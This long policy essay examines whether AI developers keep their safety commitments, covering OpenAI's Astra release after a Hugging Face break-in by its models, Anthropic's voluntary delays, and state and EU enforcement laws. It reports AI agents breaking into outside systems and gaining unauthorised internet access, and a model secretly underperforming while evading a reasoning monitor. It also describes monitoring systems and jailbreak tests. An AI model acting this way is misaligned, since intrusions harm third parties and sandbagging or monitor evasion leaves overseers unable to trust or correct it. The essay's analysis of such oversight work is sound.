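Several experts thought this showed that OpenAI had already crossed its Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models over the threshold. But he saw room for dispute, since "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than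 the models had used. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned.

The first condition requires that a model could exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems, which one break-in doesn't prove. The second condition fits better because it needs only one new kind of attack on one hardened target. Whether the incident met it depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was. OpenAI later listed GPT-5.6 Sol among its High models and called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never designated the unreleased model Critical.

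The incident did more damage to OpenAI's position in the February dispute. A model that acts by itself for days seems to have long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading, the company now needed safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. Johnston asked where they were. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on its coding agents and main training runs, and hadn't monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. The test environment also lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, which the company believed, after testing them retrospectively, would have prevented the incident.

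This doesn't settle whether OpenAI breached the High clause, since a test isn't obviously "large-scale internal deployment". But the clause was meant to deal with this kind of danger, and OpenAI had known since February that the wording was unclear and still hadn't changed it.

### From a possible Critical model to a release

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It stressed that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

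| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
| August 18 | Reported the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
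| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its strongest cybersecurity functions restricted |

In its September 1 account, OpenAI dated its two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident, not from the concern that Astra might be Critical, and said that it then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The August 7 announcement led to a narrower pause. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it was pausing only the Astra activities that did not meet the new controls, "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely".

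OpenAI said that by August 18 some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of other tasks were still waiting. It gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. It had also built a monitoring system in which detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. In the most serious cases, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would require additional computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

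The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so the pause probably delayed later models more than this launch. OpenAI restarted the run four days before it formally called Astra Critical, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The evidence for the Critical label came mostly from OpenAI's own experts. They asked Astra to attack widely used software and supervised it, but weren't allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they had Astra try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, which tested Astra separately,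 found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

At launch, OpenAI offered the advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction was substantial. When OpenAI asked Astra to write code showing that a security flaw could be exploited, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

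### Who set the Critical standard, and when?

OpenAI had promised to halt only until it specified a Critical standard, so the timing of that standard matters. On August 7 it listed some controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. On August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. On September 1, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", it said it aimed to stop malicious users from exploiting Astra's hacking skills and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

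Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when it specified the standard. If the August 7 list counts as the standard, OpenAI specified it within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, and the halt lasted almost no time. If the standard was not finished until August 18, OpenAI continued some work on Astra on days when it arguably should have stopped. If the standard dates from September 1, OpenAI restarted its largest run before it had one.

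OpenAI could reply that the halt didn't apply until September 1, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical. By then it had judged the safeguards good enough for release, so there was nothing left to halt. But in February it had treated a model as High because it couldn't rule out that level. Under the same approach, Astra would have counted as Critical from August 7. OpenAI did apply its strictest controls to Astra from about that date, which suggests it accepted some of the consequences of the Critical label before using it.

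According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. The card also lists internal safeguards, including encryption, access controls, universal monitoring, alignment tests that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company, and an initial period of restricted use. But it doesn't specify when these became the Critical standard or who approved them.

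It was also unclear who was doing this work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

### Signs that the rule worked

OpenAI disclosed the possible crossing within a day, although outsiders had no access to the test results. A calculating firm might have kept testing until it could announce the danger and the solution together. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

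OpenAI also gave Astra the Critical label despite some evidence for a lower one. Irregular did not find a successful attack on a fully hardened target, which would have been a respectable reason to keep the model at High. If a firm treats its commitments as priced risks, its test results should tend to fall just below the threshold, but Astra's crossed it.

The safeguards also seem to have improved. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving disallowed help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Four outside companies looked for serious ways round Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. In February, by contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours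 to find a general method of getting forbidden answers from GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had extended its misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". It will keep paying this cost for as long as it runs the monitoring, including after the publicity fades.

But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful in August. Its models had just broken into another company, and a second incident, involving a model it had rushed out, would have been disastrous. L in the earlier inequality was very high, so even a firm that treated its framework as a priced risk might have accepted a delay of several weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure "the real test".

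### Signs that it bent

OpenAI seems to have decided early to release Astra. In August, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company planned to make it available to the general public, and argued against restricting powerful technology to a small group, according to TechCentral.ie. Altman could still have been willing to withhold the model, but he also has the final say on whether its safeguards are good enough, and he had said publicly that he wanted to release it.

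OpenAI did not formally confirm that Astra was Critical until the post in which it also judged the safeguards sufficient, two days before it released the model. The two investigations may simply have finished together. But as a result, Astra was never a confirmed Critical model while OpenAI considered its safeguards inadequate for release.

Astra also launched with a weakness that more time might have helped to fix. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. This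 is a problem for a policy based on thresholds, because a model that hides its abilities may never appear to cross a threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra carrying out tasks on its own. A company that treated its framework as a hard limit might have waited for those results. Under OpenAI's framework, if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold despite that ability.

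OpenAI had a reasonable, though not overwhelming, argument for launching despite this weakness. It had found the weakness mainly by instructing Astra to evade monitors, and in ordinary tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack in the simulated break-in test. They were much worse at detecting deliberate underperformance, but that is a less immediate danger than a break-in.

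Critics can't show that OpenAI rushed to meet a deadline. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it never announced the original launch date. On September 1, two days before the release, it still declined to give a specific date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If OpenAI had planned to launch in early August, it gave up about a month of sales. If it had always planned to launch in September, the public release may not have been delayed at all.

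### What the wording leaves open

When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case supports this criticism. If OpenAI had promised that its monitors would catch at least 90% of attempts to deceive them, even by a model trying to hide, anyone could have compared the figures in the system card with that promise, and Astra would have failed on some tests. The framework's actual wording, "sufficiently minimize", allows OpenAI to publish the same figures and launch.

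The vagueness also makes it harder for OpenAI to prove that it behaved well. It may have held Astra to a demanding standard written before it knew how the model would perform, but a company that lowered its standard to fit the model could have published much the same system card.

This limits how much the episode should change anyone's mind. Suppose an outsider thinks a firm with a hard limit would have handled Astra this way 80% of the time, and a calculating firm 60% of the time, because the break-in had made carelessness so risky. If the outsider first thought the two equally likely, the chance that OpenAI treats its framework as a hard limit would rise from 50% to only 57%. These figures are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that give a much stronger result.

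A better framework would help, and OpenAI had promised a clearer one during the February dispute. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters when it announced the rewrite in August that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

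OpenAI launched Astra before finishing that rewrite, though it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, usefully describes current practice but isn't a new version of the framework. A description binds a company less than a rule does, because the company can change its practices without breaking a promise.

Some of the missing evidence should already exist. The framework requires OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them, and it allows employees to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations. Those records could show when the company adopted the Critical standard, whether the group ever asked for more time, and what the group knew about the launch plans when it recommended release.

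## Delays that no rule required

OpenAI handled Astra under a written but loosely worded framework. Anthropic, by contrast, presented the several delays it announced on November 30, 2026, as its own choice. Such a delay may show how much a company will give up for safety when no rule requires it to, but it can't show that the company keeps its promises, because the company never promised to delay.

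### What Anthropic announced

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted every developer to act as if that incident had happened to it. At the time, the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to admit embedded evaluators.

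In his second essay, in November, he announced four more measures.

| Measure | How long it lasts | What Anthropic gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time in the race to build that model |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Sales |
| Move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work | Indefinitely, for dozens of others who moved earlier | Research on more capable models |
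| Wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones | 14 days, as an experiment | Faster research |

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). During the training delay, Anthropic plans to fix security flaws, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean its training data, and replace some outside software with its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

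These are mostly experiments or single decisions. Amodei called them "first steps" towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposed in the same essay, and hoped to formalise them over time. The training delay applies to one model and doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying the next. The pause on releases comes closest to following a rule, because Anthropic's policy still requires misuse safeguards for some dangerous models. But the company relied on its own judgment, since Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard "that we believe more capable models require".

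### When a sacrifice is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly action can reveal something that words can't. In a simple version of his model, a productive worker is worth $100,000 to an employer over the length of a job and an unproductive one $50,000, but employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs the productive worker $20,000 in fees and effort, and the unproductive worker $40,000 because he finds studying harder.

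Suppose employers pay $100,000 to anyone with two years of education and $50,000 to everyone else. A productive worker spends $40,000 on the education to earn the extra $50,000. An unproductive worker would have to spend $80,000, so he doesn't. Employers can now tell the two apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful. If employers asked for only one year, both workers would get it and employers would learn nothing about which was productive.

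A six-week delay costs two equally successful developers the same amount of money, so something else has to separate them. A developer that cares about safety also values the safety it gains. Let C be the cost of the delay, R the value of the better reputation it brings, and V the value the committed developer puts on the extra safety. An uncommitted developer delays only if R is greater than C. A committed one delays if R + V is greater than C. The delay therefore distinguishes them only when

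R < C < R + V

Suppose a six-week delay costs $360 million, the earlier figure for an expensive one, while R is $200 million and V is $250 million. The committed developer delays because it gains $450 million, more than the delay costs. The uncommitted developer doesn't, because it would have a net loss of $160 million. If R were $400 million, both would delay. To learn something from Anthropic's announcement, an outsider therefore needs some idea of both what the delay cost and what it earned.

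### What six weeks costs

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. A delay of that length may also mean more lost progress than it did a year earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

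But Anthropic won't lose all of that progress. It is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". Meanwhile, it can use the chips it had set aside for the training run to do other work, such as serving customers.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, produced a much smaller estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The model accounts for Anthropic continuing its research, and the group thought the estimate was slightly too low. One likely reason for the small effect is that a company that keeps doing research can start training later but with better methods.

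Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right. If Anthropic's next model reaches customers a month late, the company could lose a lot of business to competitors even though the world gets dangerous AI only two days later. The forecast also leaves out part of the delay's purpose, since a model that arrives two days later but is much harder to steal may be considerably safer.

Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, even though it looks like the smaller sacrifice. A developer that uses each new model to help build the next one loses time at every step. In the AI Futures Project's model, if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

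Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimated that a wait of that length would cause a delay of three and a half to five months, and that a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two months, generously assuming that the waits began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. It stressed that these were the medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait, and only as an experiment, so two months is closer to an upper limit on the delay it has agreed to.

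### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic needed a better reputation for safety in November. It had gone public eleven days before the announcement. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day, calling for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

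Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on November 30, after it announced the delay, and closed up 15.9 percent. A single day's trading is poor evidence of how investors respond to delays, because other news also moves share prices. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. If announcing a delay reliably raised share prices this much, R would be far greater than C, and any developer with shareholders would want to announce one. But Amodei couldn't have known how investors would react.

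He is open about wanting the reputation. His "race to the top" depends on it, because other companies will copy a safety measure if it helps Anthropic recruit staff or win customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this practice but worried that candidates might praise the measure to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. A reputational motive doesn't make the delay insincere, but it makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity.

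### Earlier sacrifices

The November measures would be more convincing if they were part of a pattern. In October, Amodei responded to criticism of Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had earlier criticised OpenAI's reading of its framework. Amodei listed things Anthropic had done over the past year that helped safety and hurt the company commercially. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), these included supporting California's Senate Bill 53, filtering biology requests very aggressively, delaying the Mythos model, clashing with the US Department of War, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and contributing 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

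The biology filters and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies are among the better signals because they cost Anthropic money for as long as it keeps them, whether or not anyone notices. Its support for limits on exporting advanced chips is harder to interpret because the limits also hold back its Chinese rivals.

Mythos is the closest parallel to the November pause. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. The restriction probably cost the company sales, but a restricted release can also bring in revenue from the selected customers and advertise the model's power.

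Mowshowitz accepted that the items on Amodei's list had cost Anthropic a lot and didn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company's decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. This matters because a company reveals little by giving up something it couldn't have had. For instance, a developer without enough chips to offer a very large model to everyone would lose little by restricting it.

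Calvin's own list included Anthropic's $500 billion worth of deals for computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its research, and its decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment. Amodei replied that the first two were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. He defended the change to the pause commitment as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei wants people to judge Anthropic by what it has chosen to give up, but he also wants the company to stay free to choose differently next time. His examples are reasonable grounds for trusting the people who currently run the company, but weaker grounds for expecting it to make the same choices under greater pressure or with different executives.

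### Models that other companies held back

Developers withheld models long before they had safety policies. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November. Meta kept its speech generator Voicebox from the public in 2023, also citing misuse. Neither model was an important product at the time, so the developers probably gave up little by holding them back.

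Google gave up more with its chatbot LaMDA, which it demonstrated in May 2021 but opened to the public only in limited tests. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google executives told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public. Google's caution may have been genuine, but it didn't last once delay put the company at a disadvantage to a rival.

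Recent cases in which Google DeepMind or Meta gave up a valuable launch for safety are harder to find. Either company may have delayed models without announcing it. A secret delay would be better evidence of sincerity than a public one because it wouldn't improve the company's reputation, but outsiders can't credit a company for a delay they don't know about.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. This delay was separate from OpenAI's pause over Astra in August. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. If so, outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's priorities from that delay than they could from a pause after a frightening failure.

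### Why Anthropic might have delayed

Genuine concern explains much of what Anthropic did. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the training delay without moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, away from building its models. Genuine concern is also compatible with such a short delay. In the LessWrong discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter imagined a company that gives AI development an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads the race and 60 percent if someone else does. Stopping alone would lower those odds by giving up the company's lead, but a delay short enough to preserve the lead could make sense.

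Anthropic may also have wanted to put pressure on its rivals. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. Johnson interpreted the pause as an attempt to nudge other frontier developers into calling for a larger halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sceptical about the September essay. He thought Amodei's concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't "worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thought that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they get in its way.

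Anthropic's support for a law that would make all developers slow down together fits two motives. A company in the lead benefits from such a law because its rivals can't use the time to catch up. Anthropic would also want the law if it sincerely believed its February argument against pausing alone.

The delay might also have happened anyway. A second LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on the later stages of their training. In that case, C would be close to zero. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be losing people's trust for a very small gain. Misleading the public about its plans is also riskier for a company once its shares are publicly traded, because investors can sue.

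These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but the delay may still have been partly convenient, for example if the training data would have been two weeks late anyway. METR's evaluators inside the company could check by asking for the training schedule from before the decision.

### Restraint without a rule

If Anthropic gave up the full six weeks purely out of concern for safety, that would show that V is large, but not that it treats any of its commitments as a hard limit. A company that values safety highly may still be weighing it against money, and if so, it will stop delaying when enough money is at stake. The pulp mill in British Columbia that stopped using chlorine was also sincere, but its commitment didn't last once its losses mounted.

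A company that delays voluntarily can also choose when to do it. Like the priced-risk firm in the earlier example, it may wait when a delay costs $20 million a week and go ahead when one costs $60 million a week. Outsiders will hear about the first decision but probably not the second, since companies don't announce the delays they decided against. After a few years, the company could have an impressive record of voluntary delays without ever having waited when it was very expensive.

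Voluntary delays are also hard to hold a company to. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If training starts in January, critics won't be able to tell whether the company met its standard or lowered it, just as they couldn't with Astra. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the security and alignment requirements for its next model before deciding whether to extend the delay, along with METR's view of whether it has met them. It might then have to choose publicly between missing its own standard and letting a rival get ahead.

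## What changes when the law enforces a company's own policy

If Anthropic wrote those requirements into its safety framework, California could fine it for ignoring them. Since January 1, 2026, the state has been able to penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own published policy. The European Union gained a related power in August 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. Developers still write most of their own rules under these laws, but governments can now enforce them.

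### Three laws

California's Senate Bill 53 applies in full to companies that have trained, or plan to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must explain how the company handles ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal deployment.

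The company decides what the framework promises. It must explain how it sets its thresholds, but it doesn't have to set them at any particular level or promise to pause when a model reaches one. A developer therefore has to halt if it promised to, but it can meet a promise to consider appropriate measures without taking any.

Some duties apply whatever the framework contains. A developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, summarizing the risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Google's 22-day delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule today. The law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would struggle to describe a release to the general public that way.

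SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. That defence doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misreads its own policy can still be in breach. But the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

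A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. It could therefore loosen a rule and launch a model weeks before explaining the change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York went further than California by giving a new office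 in its Department of Financial Services the power to write additional rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). That office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, offers one way to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and carry it out. It can proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it sets itself. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

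| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers publish** | Framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the framework, where that helps reduce risk |
| **Must they follow their own framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they rely on the code |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
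| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| **Enforcement began or begins** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

California has not raised the maximum penalty since passing the law. The penalty section in Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) matches the 2025 text.

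### Ten minutes of revenue

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A developer with half that revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in a little over ten minutes.

A delay to one new model doesn't cost a company all its revenue, because customers keep paying for the old ones. The earlier example assumed that a six-week delay would cost either $120 million or $360 million, which is roughly 2% or 6% of this developer's revenue over the period. Becker's inequality, C < p × F, shows how likely a fine has to be before a calculating firm will accept the delay. Rearranged, it becomes

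p > C ÷ F

| Maximum fine | Share of one week's revenue | Chance needed for a $120 million delay | Chance needed for a $360 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 0.1% | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 0.3% | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| $1.5 billion (EU, 3% of $50 billion) | 156% | 8% | 24% |

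Even if California were certain to discover the violation and win in court, the developer would save at least $119 million by launching early. New York's original maximum of $30 million wouldn't have changed its decision either. The American fines look small even for the smallest company they cover in full. If a six-week delay cost a developer with annual revenue of $500 million 2% of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $1.15 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

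The penalty applies to each violation, so the total could be higher. But to match the cost of a $360 million delay, the state would have to prove 360 violations, each penalized at the maximum rate, and SB 53 doesn't define how to count them. If a company releases one model without one required safeguard, a court might count that as a single violation.

The European figure overstates the deterrent for a fast-growing developer, because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's revenue. If a developer's revenue had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum would be $300 million. Even if detection were certain, a firm that weighed the fine against the cost of delay would not accept the longer delay.

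California's fine is better suited to enforcing promises that cost little to keep. Publishing a safety framework might take $100,000 worth of staff time, so a 10% chance of the maximum $1 million fine would be enough to justify the expense. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a policy ten months after the deadline, and a fine of this size could plausibly have helped. But a small fine could also make violations more likely. Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine. Similarly, a developer that once feared some drastic response to breaking a pause commitment can now weigh the benefits of breaking it against a known maximum fine.

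### Losses beyond the fine

That spreadsheet would be badly incomplete, because SB 53 leaves a company's liability under other laws in place. If O stands for all the other losses that follow from discovery, the expected loss becomes

L = p × (F + O)

If the chance of discovery is one in four, F and O must total more than $1.44 billion to outweigh a delay that costs $360 million. California's fine is less than a thousandth of that total.

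The law may do more by raising p, the chance of discovery, than by imposing a fine. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. In the earlier two-firm example, a developer had a 50% chance of a discovery that would cost it $400 million, so its expected loss was $200 million. If these rules raised that chance to 70%, the expected loss would grow by $80 million, while the fine would add only $700,000.

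Older consumer laws can also cost companies more than the new AI fines, even though their penalties look smaller. California's Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so two defendants could together owe $5,000 for each violation. If a court counted 80 dangerous incidents as 80 violations, they would owe $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they would owe $5 billion.

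Florida's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the Florida Attorney General's Office also alleged negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and that it named Sam Altman personally. An executive who may have to pay with his own money has a reason for caution that isn't included in a company's profit forecast.

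People harmed by a model may also sue, and the developer's own framework could help them show which precautions it thought necessary. But damages can deter a company only up to what it can pay, because its shareholders lose nothing more once a disaster has bankrupted it. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

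Investors can sue over false statements long before any disaster. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion assures investors that it follows its safety framework, and its shares fall 5% when they learn that it doesn't, a loss of $50 billion on paper. If those who bought shares because of the false assurance recovered even 2% of that, the company would pay $1 billion. These investors would have to prove that the statement was misleading and that it caused their loss, which is difficult if the framework was vague.

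Customers may leave too. A bank can't easily keep buying from a supplier after a court rules that the supplier broke its own safety policy, though the bank might have ignored the same accusation from a campaign group.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is the remedy that comes closest to turning a priced risk into a hard limit. If a judge orders a developer to stop a kind of test until its monitoring works, the developer can't simply pay and carry on, because judges can punish defiance with mounting fines or jail. Holmes made an exception to his "bad man" view of law for such orders. SB 53 allows injunctions to protect whistleblowers but only a fine against a developer that breaks its framework.

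### California v. OpenAI

This may help explain why California relied on older laws for its first major case against a frontier developer. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company. He is also seeking civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

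OpenAI's own statements are central to the case. Bonta alleges that the company told the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. If he is right, a company can break the law by describing its safeguards inaccurately, even if no AI statute requires those safeguards.

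An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

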